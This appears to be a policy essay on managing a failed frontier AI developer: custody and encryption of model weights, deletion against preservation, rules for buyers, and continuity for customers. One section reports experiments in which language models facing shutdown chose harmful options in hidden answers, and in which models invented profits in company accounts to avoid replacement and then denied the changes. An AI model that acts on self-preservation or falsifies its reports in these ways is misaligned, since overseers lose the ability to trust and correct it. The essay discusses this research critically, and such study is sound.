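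Only a government could order every other holder to hand over or delete its copies. But a government also has a conflict of interest, as Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War suggests, because an agency that took custody of a model could use it in ways the developer had refused to allow. A civilian agency that stored the weights but could not decrypt them on its own would be easier to trust.

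Escrow agents already hold source code for software companies and release it to customers if a company fails. With dangerous model weights, the agent's main task would instead be to keep them from getting out.

No candidate does well in every column, so it makes sense to divide the job. One organization can store the encrypted weights while several others hold parts of the key.

### How split keys work

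An arrangement for a frontier developer might work like this:

1. While it is still healthy, the developer encrypts a copy of its weights with a long random key.
2. It stores the encrypted file with a host that never sees the key.
3. It splits the key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, and then destroys the original key.
4. It gives one share each to, say, a supervisor, an escrow agent, a nonprofit, its own board and a court-approved expert.
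5. A contract states when the holders may combine their shares, for example to move the weights to an approved buyer.
6. If that happens, three holders enter their shares into a secure device, which decrypts the weights inside the new facility without showing anyone the full key.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way of splitting a key in 1979. The simplest version needs two shares. Suppose the key is 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. One holder gets the point (1, 11) and another gets (2, 15). Together they can draw the line and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis, at 7. A holder with a single point learns nothing, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. To require three shares, the developer uses a curve that can only be drawn from three points. Real systems use very large numbers and a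 special arithmetic so that no one can guess the key.

If a thief has a 5% chance of getting each of the five holders' shares, and these chances are independent, the chance of getting at least three is about 0.1%. Likewise, if each holder has an independent 5% chance of accidentally losing its share for good, the chance that too few remain to rebuild the key is also about 0.1%.

Split keys protect weights only in storage. To serve customers, a model has to run on chips that can read its weights, so every running copy still needs ordinary security. Chips that keep data encrypted during processing reduce this exposure, and the Code recommends them where appropriate. The arrangement also adds another copy of the weights, so it helps most when the developer deletes its stray copies at the same time.

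US courts often refuse to enforce a clause that takes effect merely because a company has gone bankrupt, and the automatic stay could delay a transfer of the weights. A better trigger would be an event before the bankruptcy filing, such as a drop in security staff below an agreed minimum.

### Delete or keep?

Deletion ends the risk of theft if it reaches every copy. Encryption makes this much easier, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable. US government guidance on wiping storage accepts this method. Under the three-of-five arrangement, three holders could make the weights unrecoverable by destroying their shares.

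Proving that the weights have been deleted is much harder than deleting them, because an auditor can watch engineers wipe every location in the registry but can't rule out an unrecorded copy.

Some developers have accepted deletion as a last resort. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted by METR, said "we will delete model weights" if a model needed stronger security than the company could provide and temporary measures also fell short. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

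Deleting the weights means losing evidence as well as the money a buyer would have paid. People suing over harm may need to show how the model behaved, and investigators may want to repeat what it did. Researchers could later use better methods to look for hidden flaws that today's tests miss. Some evidence can be kept without the weights. The Code commits signatories to keep descriptions of a model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, but no one can run new experiments on those descriptions.

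As a sensible compromise, unless a court needs them, the custodian could delete helpful-only versions and spare checkpoints soon after taking over, because specialists can make a new helpful-only version from the main weights. It could keep one encrypted, offline copy of each main model until the lawsuits end or free models overtake it. If nobody will pay to guard that copy, deleting it is safer.

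### Anthropic's promise to preserve its models

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models that it uses significantly inside the company from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025). Its reasons are that some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Most speculatively, Anthropic also thinks the models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. When it retires a model, the company also interviews the model about its development and use, and keeps the record with the weights.

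Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. Anthropic usually shuts down old models entirely, but it made an exception for Opus 3. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* notes that Anthropic has made no similar commitment for future models, because the cost of offering them grows with their number. Storing a model is far cheaper than running it for the public.

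In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the promise for going beyond anything he had seen at other labs, and asked for more work on keeping old models accessible. The time limit matters more for resolution, because the commitment guarantees nothing after the company's end, which is when a custodian would take over. The words "at minimum" leave room for a longer arrangement, but Anthropic named no successor and set aside no money. A voluntary public statement would probably not stop a bankruptcy trustee from selling or deleting the weights.

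The promise could also make a failure somewhat harder to manage, because Anthropic will by then have accumulated years of old models. The weakest will hardly need guarding, but someone will have to decide what to do with the rest, and the promise has no exception for weights that nobody can keep secure. Anthropic could fill this gap with little effort by stating in advance which models to delete if the company closes and who would receive the others.

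### Proving that a developer still has the weights

Outsiders can't currently check whether a developer has kept such a promise. A proposal published online in 2026 would use a technique called proof of retrievability. The developer would register a digital fingerprint of the model file when archiving it, then publish a short mathematical proof at regular intervals that it still has the matching file. Anyone could check the proof, which reveals nothing about the weights. An outside auditor would have to confirm at the start that the file is the model, since a developer could otherwise register a file full of zeros.

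The proposal estimates that storing one model would cost a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with backup copies. This is well under 0.1% of the model's training cost. The estimate covers storage on ordinary cloud servers, not protection against a determined thief. Staffing one guard post around the clock would take five employees. At an assumed $200,000 each a year, they would cost $30m over the same thirty years, or 3,000 times as much as the storage. One vault could hold many models, which would spread the cost of guarding it.

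These proofs would help a custodian confirm that a failing developer hadn't lost or quietly destroyed its weights. They can't show that only one copy exists, so they don't help against theft.

### Safeguards decay first

Encrypted weights can be stored unchanged for years, but the safeguards around a running model weaken when people stop maintaining them. Attackers keep finding new ways to phrase forbidden requests, and someone has to update the filters. The policies that METR compares treat this as continuous work. Anthropic's calls for quick repair when users get around the safeguards, Google DeepMind's includes detecting and patching such attacks, and Cohere's uses human reviewers. During the Fable shutdown, Anthropic had a new filter ready within three weeks, which a safety team as small as the one left at Character.AI would have found difficult.

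Layoffs also raise the risk from insiders. Employees who have lost their pay and their shares may still have working passwords. Under the Code, signatories should check at least every six months who has access to the weights, but a failing company can lose most of its staff much faster. A custodian would have to cancel employees' passwords on the day they leave.

Stored weights and a running service need different rules. If too few people remain to update the filters and watch for misuse, the operator should limit the model to vetted customers or switch it off, and spend its remaining money on guarding the weights.

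### Keeping the safety team

A failing company can offer retention pay, a bonus for employees who stay until a set date or until they have handed over their work. Since 2005, US bankruptcy law has made it very difficult to pay executives merely for staying. Judges have more freedom to approve bonuses for ordinary employees, who should include most security engineers. Paying 40 of them $500,000 each would cost $20m.

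Even retention bonuses may not be enough to keep staff. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, which may be worth nothing in a bankruptcy, while rivals can offer shares that are still rising. Timing is an even bigger problem. At Character.AI, a bonus that a judge approved weeks after a bankruptcy filing would have come too late for most employees. The developer would have to sign retention agreements while it was healthy and keep the money where creditors couldn't reach it.

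The safety team could also move with the weights, as employees of the custodian or the buyer. A court could favor bids that include the team, but nobody can force engineers to work for the new owner. As a backup, developers could agree in advance to lend each other specialists, much as US electricity companies send each other repair crews after storms. The specialists would see a competitor's secrets, so they would need strict limits on what they could take back to their own employers. They would also need clear instructions for unfamiliar systems, and practicing on those systems beforehand would help.

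### Could the models themselves cause trouble?

Developers use AI systems to write code and run parts of their operations, so a custodian may take over software agents that have access to important files. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models act when a scenario threatens them with shutdown. Its 1,000 scenarios combined 20 fields of work, ten roles and five crises. In 200 of them, the crisis was the bankruptcy of the organization running the AI. An AI model wrote the scenarios, and human reviewers checked them.

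In each scenario, the model had to choose between acting ethically and being shut down, or surviving by doing something harmful. The prompt asked for two answers, a "superficial" one to show users and an "inner" one that nobody else would see. The researchers ran the test three times on each of 20 models. These are five of the results:

| Model | Harmful choice in the visible answer | Harmful choice in the hidden answer | Refused to choose |
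|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

The prompt probably explains much of the high rates. A model asked for a respectable answer and then a secret one may make the two differ just because the request implies that they should. When the researchers asked three small models for a single answer, they made the harmful choice in 4% to 8% of cases, compared with 14% to 46% of the hidden answers. These rates also combine all five crises, so they don't isolate the effect of bankruptcy.

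A smaller experiment more closely resembled the situation of a failing company. Four models each prepared a fictional firm's accounts for five years, in five separate runs. In the prompt, the researchers warned that the board would replace the model after repeated losses and added that nobody monitored changes to the raw data. All four models reported the two profitable years correctly. For the last of the three loss-making years, three models each invented a profit in four of their five runs, and the fourth did so in two. When the researchers asked about the changes, three models denied them. A supervisor who relied on such accounts to judge when a developer would run out of cash could step in too late.

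Neither experiment reveals much about deployed systems. The models were acting out fictional situations with hints that they wouldn't be caught, and newer models have since replaced them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to uncover a model's real thoughts.

When a custodian cancels the passwords of departing employees, it should also cancel the AI agents' access to the weights, the backups and the company's accounts. This precaution is worth taking because it takes little effort. The Code already counts AI models among the insiders who might steal weights, and calls for isolating the models from surrounding systems.

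## Who could buy a failed developer or its models?

A custodian can guard a failed developer's model weights for a while, but the creditors will usually want to sell them. Whoever runs the bankruptcy has to look for the best price, and the highest bidder may have no security team. The safest buyer can guard the weights, keep the filters up to date and answer to a supervisor. Few companies can do all three, and most of those compete with the failed developer.

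No US agency is generally responsible for checking whether a buyer of model weights can keep them safe, though several can review a sale for other reasons. Lawyers have written little about failed frontier developers, and Chafetz and colleagues deliberately exclude bankrupt companies that both develop their own model and offer it to customers. The rules described below are in force unless otherwise noted, but their application to frontier weights is inference.

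### The seller's safety promises

When a judge approves a sale "free and clear", the buyer takes the weights without most of the seller's debts. The seller's safety policy wouldn't bind the buyer even without such an order, because it is a public statement about what the seller alone will do. The same is true of a promise to test models before release or to preserve old ones. Contracts with customers may contain firmer promises, but the buyer chooses which contracts to take over.

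Laws about future conduct bind a buyer that fits their definitions. California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts its main duties on those with over $500m in annual revenue. An investment firm that bought finished weights and ran them without further training might meet neither condition.

The sale contract could fill some of the gap by requiring the buyer to reach a stated level of security before receiving the weights, to admit inspectors, and to ask permission before reselling or publishing the model. But the estate that receives these promises will close soon after the sale and can't enforce them after that, so the court order would have to let a supervisor or a state attorney general do so.

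Conditions like these lower the price. Auction rules usually let a bankrupt company choose the "highest or otherwise best" offer, so it can sometimes accept less from a careful buyer. In the earlier invented example, the sale brought $500m. If a safer buyer offers $470m, the lender still gets its $350m in full, but the unsecured creditors get $60m instead of $90m, or about 3.3 cents on the dollar instead of 5. Some of those creditors are people the model has harmed, and a judge would hesitate to make them pay for other people's safety when no law requires it. If a law barred unqualified buyers, the $500m bid would not count and the judge would not face this choice.

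### Four existing checks

| Check | Who decides | Time | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment | a committee of agencies led by the Treasury; only the president can block a deal | up to 105 days, or slightly longer in unusual cases | American buyers |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | hours for an order by letter, often weeks or months for a license | sales within the United States |
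| Mergers | the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or Justice Department, which must go to court to block a deal | 15 days in a bankruptcy sale, often months if the agency asks for more documents | buyers with poor security but little market power |
| Privacy | the bankruptcy judge, advised by an ombudsman | set by the court, often weeks | models without personal data |

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review a foreign takeover of an American business, including one in bankruptcy. It can approve a deal on conditions, such as an outside monitor or limits on who may enter a building. Breaking those conditions can cost the buyer $5m or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Of the existing checks, this comes closest to restricting what a buyer does after the sale.

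A bankrupt company's military business can be sold separately from the rest, as happened with the battery maker A123 Systems. A123 went bankrupt in October 2012, and the Chinese company Wanxiang won the auction that December with a bid of about $257m. An American company bought the military business, and CFIUS cleared Wanxiang's purchase in January 2013. An AI developer would be harder to divide, because the military and the public may use the same weights.

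A full CFIUS review can take about twice as long as the fifty days between Character.AI's bankruptcy filing and its auction. CFIUS has no authority over an American buyer with American owners, however careless that buyer is. A foreign company that only licensed a copy of the weights, without taking over staff or customers, might not count as buying a business.

**Export controls.** In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. It stopped enforcing the control that May and formally removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule that removed it also restricted Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in data centers abroad. As of late 2026, US export law therefore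 has detailed rules for advanced chips but no category for model weights.

The removal of the export license requirement for model weights may also weaken foreign investment review. Some foreign buyers must notify CFIUS only if the American company has technology that would need a license to be exported to them, and having model weights alone may no longer trigger that requirement. CFIUS can still review a deal that nobody reported.

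Broader export restrictions remain, including those on embargoed countries, military intelligence users and companies on US blacklists. BIS extended the blacklists to foreign firms at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended that rule until November 10, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the rule will return automatically unless something such as trade negotiations causes another delay.

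The government can also act by letter, as it did with Anthropic's Fable. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed that order and did not need to. An order issued that quickly could stop a dangerous foreign sale in the middle of an auction. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which an Anthropic customer argued that the order exceeded the department's powers. The order also covered "in-country" transfers, but in export law this means a change of user within a foreign country, so the order would not stop one American company from selling weights to another.

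Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds in an existing category for newly controlled items. Bidders would then know before the auction whether they needed a license.

Companies must report most mergers and acquisitions above $133.9m (the 2026 threshold; Torys, 2026) to the US antitrust agencies and wait before closing them. The agencies assess whether a deal would harm competition, so a buyer with no market share would probably pass even if it had no security staff.

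A strong rival would have more difficulty, but it could use the failing-firm defense. It would have to show that the developer would soon be unable to pay its debts, could not recover through Chapter 11, and had searched in good faith for a buyer less harmful to competition. The agencies count any offer above liquidation value as a reasonable alternative, so an unknown investor who offers slightly more than that could prevent a rival with an excellent security team from using the defense. The agencies could avoid this by requiring the alternative buyer to be able to guard the weights, though nobody appears to have proposed such a requirement.

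**Privacy.** The ombudsman and the states gave Character.AI's users some protection. A 2025 Justice Department rule restricts sales of large sets of sensitive American data to companies tied to China and a few other countries. These protections apply to a model only to the extent that it was trained on personal data or can reproduce it. A model trained entirely on public scientific papers could help someone design a weapon without raising any privacy problem.

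### Consent before sale

Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to transfer a nuclear plant's license without the written consent of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. This includes indirect transfers, such as the sale of the company that holds the license, and it applies in bankruptcy too. The new owner has to show that it has the skill and money to run the plant. Lenders can accept a plant as collateral, but they can't take possession of it without the NRC's consent.

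FirstEnergy Solutions, an Ohio power company with three nuclear plants, went bankrupt in March 2018. Under its reorganization plan, creditors were to become its owners. The company asked the NRC to approve the license transfers in April 2019, received consent that December, and left bankruptcy in February 2020 under a new name.

An AI law could similarly make bidders prove that they can guard the weights before they compete on price. But an eight-month wait would be too long. A nuclear plant can sell electricity while its owner waits, whereas a failed developer's models quickly lose value and its engineers may leave. A supervisor could approve potential buyers in advance, much as the FDIC invites only qualified bidders when it sells a failing bank. Having fewer bidders would lower sale prices and make loans more expensive for developers. That seems a reasonable cost for a model whose theft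 could endanger the public, but not for one like Character.AI's.

### Hiring the staff instead of buying the company

A rival can avoid nearly all these checks by hiring a developer's best people and paying for a license to its technology. Google's deal with Character.AI was one of several:

| Deal | Who moved | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection AI, 2024 | the founders and 70 employees | $620m for a license, and $30m for a promise not to sue over the hiring |
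| Amazon and Adept AI, 2024 | the founders and about 66% of employees | Adept had been valued at over $1bn |
| Nvidia and the chipmaker Groq, 2025 | the founder, the president and about 80% of engineers | $20bn, officially for a license |

The first two rows come from American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, and the Groq figures from the Progressive Policy Institute.

Merger reporting applies to purchases of shares or assets, so it doesn't cover hiring a developer's employees, and it usually doesn't cover taking a non-exclusive license. CFIUS has no role if the hiring company is American. Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* adds that the hiring company doesn't take on the target's liabilities, and that speed is the main business reason for these deals.

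US officials have begun to object to acquihires. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency intended to investigate them, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). He also said that no single rule determines when an acquihire becomes a reportable acquisition, as Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) notes. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three Democratic senators, argue that the deals concentrate the industry and could raise prices.

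The agencies have a rule against structuring a deal to avoid reporting it. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) discusses whether the rule covers Nvidia's deal with Groq. A company can plausibly answer that it chose the structure for speed or to leave liabilities behind.

Bankruptcy law offers a partial remedy afterwards, since no court can order the engineers to return. If an insolvent company sold a license too cheaply and went bankrupt within two years, a trustee can try to recover the difference. The trustee can also try to recover money the company paid its investors while insolvent. Inflection used its license money to pay investors, though it didn't go bankrupt.

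These deals can help or harm safety. The people who understand a model's weaknesses move to a company that can pay them and probably has better security. But few people may be left to guard the original weights, and the license may add a second copy. A law could require both companies to notify a supervisor before a large group of security staff moves, and to agree on who will guard or delete the weights left behind. This idea is an inference from the pattern above, not a published proposal.

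### Do special governance rules survive?

Some developers have unusual structures meant to keep investors from having the final say. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), neither the trust's stock nor the founders' share gives its holder any claim on the company's money. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

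Anthropic's founders lose their extra vote if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of them left during a crisis, control could change hands before it ended.

Directors chosen by the trust could still favor a careful buyer in Chapter 11, but creditors can ask the judge to put a bankruptcy trustee in charge or move the case to Chapter 7. In a reorganization, creditors who can't be paid in full often become the new owners, and the plan cancels the old shares. The Bankruptcy Code also requires the charter of a reorganized company to prohibit new non-voting shares and to divide votes appropriately among the classes of stock. Anthropic's strategic partners hold non-voting shares, so at least that part of the structure would probably have to change.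 If the company sold its weights, the trust would have no authority over the buyer.

Suppliers would probably be among the largest creditors. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417bn. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google and Broadcom supply the company, offer it financing and bought shares when it went public. Google could therefore be Anthropic's supplier, lender, shareholder and competitor at once, and might also bid for its models. A lender with the weights as collateral can normally bid the debt it is owed instead of cash, which gives it an advantage over outside bidders.

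OpenAI's nonprofit foundation would be in a similar position to Anthropic's trust. After the October 2025 restructuring, it held about 26% of the company and the right to appoint its directors. As a shareholder, it would rank behind every creditor. Bankruptcy law's limits on how a bankrupt nonprofit can transfer its property wouldn't apply to the company that runs OpenAI's business, because that company is for-profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments from OpenAI during the restructuring. They could ask a judge to make a buyer accept those commitments, although the states had only partial success with such requests at Character.AI.

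In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise depends on the other project's success, so OpenAI's bankruptcy alone would not trigger it.

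A bankruptcy trustee could hardly keep the promise, because giving the weights to a rival for nothing would deprive the creditors of the proceeds of a sale. The board would have to act while OpenAI was still solvent, when it could not use the failing-firm defense. Competition authorities might then object to an agreement between two leading developers to stop competing. A developer that takes such a promise seriously should work out the terms with a possible partner, and discuss them with the authorities, long before it runs short of money.

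### Is a strong rival the best buyer?

Another leading developer already has a security team, the computing power to run the model and engineers who can repair its safeguards. It can also take on the failed company's staff, who may be more willing to join a competitor they respect than an unknown investor. The sale could close quickly if antitrust regulators approved it.

The main objection is concentration. US agencies measure it by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. Suppose four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, which gives 3,000 points. The smallest fails:

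- If an outsider buys it and keeps it running, the total stays at 3,000.
- If it closes and its customers spread over the others in proportion to their size, the total rises to about 3,580.
- If the largest developer buys it and keeps all its customers, the total rises to 3,800.

A sale to the leader adds 800 points compared with a sale to an outsider, but only 220 compared with closure. The objection is therefore strong when a competent outsider wants to buy and much weaker when hardly anyone does, as was the case at first with Character.AI.

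Market shares don't measure every danger of a sale to a rival. The buyer could use the failed developer's training code and unreleased models to build stronger systems faster. With fewer independent developers, a mistake in one company's safety methods would affect more users, and supervisors would have fewer companies to compare. But less competition might reduce the pressure to release models before they are ready.

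The government might also try to have the weights transferred to a rival. One commenter on *A frontier AI company should shut down* expected the US government to demand a closing developer's weights and give them to whoever had the best political connections. Another thought there was perhaps an even chance that this wouldn't happen.

Selling the developer in parts could reduce the conflict between safety and competition. A company with strong security would hold the weights and run the model, as cloud companies already do for developers, while an outsider would buy the brand, the customer contracts and the right to use the model over the internet. More companies could bid because the outsider would not need to know how to guard weights. But it would depend on its host, so it would need a long contract that fixes prices and bans the host from using the weights for its own research. If no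 bidder accepts such terms and the model is still dangerous, the supervisor would have to choose between selling to a strong rival and deleting the model. If freely available models have already overtaken it, the supervisor can sell it to the highest bidder.

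## What would happen to customers who depend on the models?

Most customers use a frontier model over the internet, so they lose access when the developer's or cloud company's servers stop. If a buyer closes the service or a custodian deletes the weights, a bank or hospital that uses the model may have to find a replacement within days.

European and British law requires financial firms to plan for losing an important technology supplier. British energy law has ways to keep customers supplied when their energy supplier goes bankrupt. The energy rules don't apply to AI developers, so the comparisons with energy below are inferences.

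### Why switching takes work

A programmer can often redirect software to another developer's model in an afternoon, but checking that the new model works as well takes much longer. Customers adjust their prompts, the written instructions for a model, by trial and error until one model gives good results. Another model may follow the same prompts differently, or format its answers in a way that the customer's software can't read. A customer that has paid for a specially trained version of the model can take its training examples elsewhere, but usually not the trained version. Regulated firms may also have to repeat their tests and internal approvals.

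Suppose a bank uses one model for 200 tasks, and moving each task to a replacement takes one team two weeks. Ten teams would need 40 weeks to move every task, but only four weeks to move the 20 most important. A month of continued service would therefore be enough to protect those 20, provided the bank knows which they are. Some customers don't know that they depend on a model, because they bought it as part of another company's software.

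Nobody appears to have published measurements of how long large customers take to switch. The notice developers give before retiring a model is a rough guide to what they consider reasonable. Anthropic promises at least 60 days, and gave about six months for Claude Opus 3. President Trump's February 2026 order against Anthropic gave the Department of War and similar agencies six months to phase out the company's technology. Fable's customers got no notice in June 2026, but they could fall back on older models, an option they would lose if the whole company closed.

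The market as a whole can move fairly quickly. Evident, a company that tracks AI use at 50 large banks, found that OpenAI's share of the banks' AI uses with a named supplier fell from about half to a third in the roughly eighteen months to the end of 2025 (Sandle, 2026). But Evident counts publicly announced uses, so the fall may mostly reflect new projects choosing Anthropic or Google rather than existing ones switching.

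### A few suppliers serve most of finance

The best figures on dependence come from finance. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76% of the financial firms surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. These add up to 168%, so at least a third of the firms use two or more of the three. But a firm with two suppliers isn't necessarily safe, since it may use one for customer service and the other for writing code, without having tested either as a backup for the other.

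Dependence on outside suppliers is also reaching the systems that matter most to firms. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). In the 2024 survey, the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all those that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2024). The top three cloud providers had a 73% share, so a bank that switches to another developer may still depend on the same cloud company. These surveys cover every kind of AI, and only 17% of the uses in 2024 involved large general-purpose models, so they are better evidence of dependence on technology suppliers in general than of dependence on frontier developers.

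In *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, Galletti and Goldman say that fraud checks could stall, suspicious payments could slip through and loan approvals could freeze. Banks have plans for doing this work by hand, but many have cut the staff and procedures they would need. Galletti and Goldman give no example of a bank where this has happened, and many fraud systems run on older, specialized models that would keep working if OpenAI or Anthropic failed.

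### What financial firms must already do

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have an exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm has to identify alternatives, work out how to move its data, and test the plan. The plan must cover the supplier's failure as well as poor service. The firm's contract must also provide a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running, but a bankrupt developer may reject the contract or lack the money to carry it out. UK bank supervisors similarly expect a plan for a "stressed exit", which includes a supplier's sudden insolvency.

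Both jurisdictions also oversee some suppliers directly. One reason is that third parties cause a third of failures in information and communications technology, according to a DORA report (Walker, 2026).

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | none | none |
| Who oversees them | the three European financial authorities | the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority |
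| What the overseers cover | technology risks to financial firms | only the specific services that the financial system relies on |

The EU authorities chose their 19 suppliers in November 2025. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on both lists, so the regimes already cover some groups that build or host frontier models. Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Officials said at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably meet the EU criteria in future. Marc Andries, who helps direct the oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). There is no timetable for adding them.

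Earlier in 2026, a committee of British MPs recommended designating AI and cloud suppliers as critical third parties (Financial Institutions News, *Government announces first critical third party designations*, 2026). The government named four cloud companies in July and five financial technology and data companies in November, and it expects the total to stay small (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). HM Treasury (2024) expected a final decision to take about six months from the regulators' recommendation. A developer that looked healthy until its cash was nearly gone could fail before that decision was made.

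Designating an AI developer as a critical supplier to financial firms would give customers only limited protection. EU overseers can inspect a supplier, fine it for refusing to cooperate, and recommend changes, but the recommendations aren't binding. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to stop using a supplier, which could cause a weak developer to fail. The UK rules come closer to requiring a wind-down plan, because a designated supplier must prepare for an orderly end to its service, including a possible transfer to another provider. Neither regime lets overseers take over a failing supplier or require it to hold enough money to close safely.

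### When every customer leaves at once

A bank can have a good exit plan that works only if other banks don't use theirs on the same day. In the earlier example, four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. If the largest closes, the other three have to serve two-thirds more requests than before. If each can serve 15% more requests than it does now, together they can take on only nine of the missing 40 percentage points. They would probably ration access or raise prices, and a small hospital could lose out to a large bank.

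The failed developer's chips would still exist, and cloud companies could eventually rent them to its rivals. But the cloud companies might first have to wait for the bankrupt developer to give up its contracts, and engineers would then need time to set up other models on the chips. Customers would also compete for the same consultants and the same few support teams.

The European Central Bank also found that firms can face shared risks from the same AI technology even when they use it for different tasks, according to an EconoTimes article, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). A regulator that looks at each exit plan separately would miss these shared risks. The EU authorities already collect registers of financial firms' technology contracts, which they used to choose the critical suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate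 critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They could also ask each firm to name its backup model and add up the demand. If fifty banks name the same backup, the supplier should have to show that it could serve them all at the same time.

### Moving customers to another supplier

When a small energy supplier fails in Great Britain, the regulator Ofgem can appoint a supplier of last resort to take on all its customers, usually within days. Homes keep their electricity and gas because separate network companies deliver them. The new supplier can recover some of its extra costs through a charge on the whole industry, which ends up on everyone's bills. Ofgem moved about 2.4 million customers this way after wholesale gas prices jumped in 2021 and 28 suppliers collapsed.

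An AI regulator could arrange for a rival to take on a failed developer's customers, as an energy regulator can when a supplier fails. This would work well for people who use a chatbot to draft emails, since most leading models can do that. It would work less well for a hospital that has spent months testing one model on medical records, because a different model may make different mistakes. The rival would also need enough chips to serve the new customers. Energy customers are easier to transfer because electricity is the same whoever sells it and the new supplier doesn't have to build a power station.

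### Bulb Energy

Bulb, an energy supplier with 1.5 million customers, was too large for a supplier of last resort. A company that took on all its customers would have had to buy their energy at very high prices while a price cap limited what it could charge. On November 24, 2021, Bulb instead became the first company to enter the special administration regime for energy suppliers. Under this regime, a court-appointed administrator must keep energy flowing at the lowest reasonable cost until the company is rescued or its customers are transferred. The administrator protects creditors' interests only as far as this goal allows. The government can fund the company in the meantime.

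Bulb's customers moved to a new company owned by Octopus Energy in December 2022, about thirteen months later. Early estimates of the public cost ran as high as £6bn, according to City AM's *Octopus to repay £3bn of Bulb nationalisation costs after supplier’s collapse*. In its 2023 *Investigation into Bulb Energy*, the National Audit Office reported that £3.02bn of public money had been spent by that January, and it expected Octopus to repay most of it. A UK Parliament paper published that year still projected a shortfall, which the government planned to recover from energy customers.

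Octopus made its last payment on September 30, 2024, and Sky News' *Octopus Energy sparks £1.5bn profit for UK from Bulb rescue* (2024) reports a suggested £1.5bn profit for taxpayers. Falling energy prices had reduced the cost of the rescue, which could have been very expensive if prices had stayed high. Some of Octopus's larger rivals went to court, complaining that the government had given it an unfair subsidy.

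Bulb shows that an administrator can keep a large service running for over a year if the law puts customers ahead of creditors and the government lends enough money. An AI developer could need far more money. At the rate OpenAI expects to use up cash in 2026, thirteen months would cost about $49bn. But an administrator would presumably stop training new models, which would cut the cost enormously, and customers would keep paying for the service. Their payments might then even cover the cost of running the existing models.

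### Keeping a possibly unsafe model running

An AI service can become more dangerous as its safety team shrinks, whereas electricity is no more dangerous when its supplier is bankrupt. Suppose a service produces 3,000 suspicious conversations a day, and 60 employees check 50 each. If only 12 employees stay, they can check 600. The administrator would have to cut suspicious traffic by 80%, bring in help, or leave most of it unchecked.

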